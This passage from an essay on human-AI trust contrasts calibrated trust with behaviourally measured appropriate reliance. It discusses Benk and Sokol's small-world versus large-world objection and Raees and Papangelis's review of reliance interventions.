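Adapting a design to a person's behaviour is slow, though, when the machine is rarely wrong. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes ten errors in 200 cases, which gives only ten chances to see whether the person accepts its mistakes. Until there are enough errors to judge from, a general design that works reasonably well for everyone is probably a better choice than one based on a guess from a questionnaire.

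### Should designers aim for trust at all?

In October 2026, Benk and Sokol argued in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust far beyond the problems it suits. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified, but that is little evidence that the decision was good. Waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might have been better than taking either path.

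Their argument depends on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the options and their possible consequences are known, even if some of the probabilities are not. In a large-world problem, people may not know all the options, or even what they want. Judging whether trust is calibrated requires knowing which recommendations are correct, by a standard that stays the same. In a large-world problem there may be no such standard, and the AI's advice may change what the person wants.

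Benk and Sokol therefore want AI tools to help people work out their goals, their options and how to decide, as well as which option to choose. They still accept that calibrating trust is useful for small-world problems.

Most experiments on the perfect automation schema involve small-world problems, such as whether a photograph contains a soldier or a bag contains a knife. The objection matters little for these problems, but it does matter when someone asks a chatbot whether to change careers.

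A defender of trust calibration could also say that the hiker's mistake was a lack of what Lee and See call specificity, since the hiker should have trusted the tool about distance but not about safety. That description is fair, but it would not have prompted the hiker to think about shelter.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) give a different reason to stop measuring trust. They argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, which means following its correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Researchers can measure this from behaviour alone. Over-reliance is the share of incorrect recommendations people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones they reject.

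Other research also supports distinguishing trust from reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which people relied more on an AI when a task was complex and uncertain, although their trust in it had not changed. In another study it cites, radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much. In both cases, a designer who looked only at the ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reliance.

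Measuring reliance does not answer Benk and Sokol's objection, however, because researchers still need to know which advice was right. It also hasn't yet produced a dependable way to improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They found that interventions had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so it is unclear how far the results apply to experts.

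Someone who is less accurate than an AI and can't tell which cases it gets wrong does best by following it every time. Yet Raees and Papangelis say that people who always follow a highly accurate AI are not relying on it appropriately, because they are merely complying. The behavioural measure also gives this person the worst possible score for over-reliance, because they accept 100% of the wrong recommendations. A fairer measure would compare people's results with the best they could have achieved given what they knew. An accurate confidence score can improve that best achievable result.

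Trust ratings are still useful when people ignore a good aid, because behaviour alone doesn't show why they ignore it. Someone who lost trust in a poor early version may need to see evidence that the aid has improved, while someone who trusts it but finds it slow to switch on needs a quicker way to do so.
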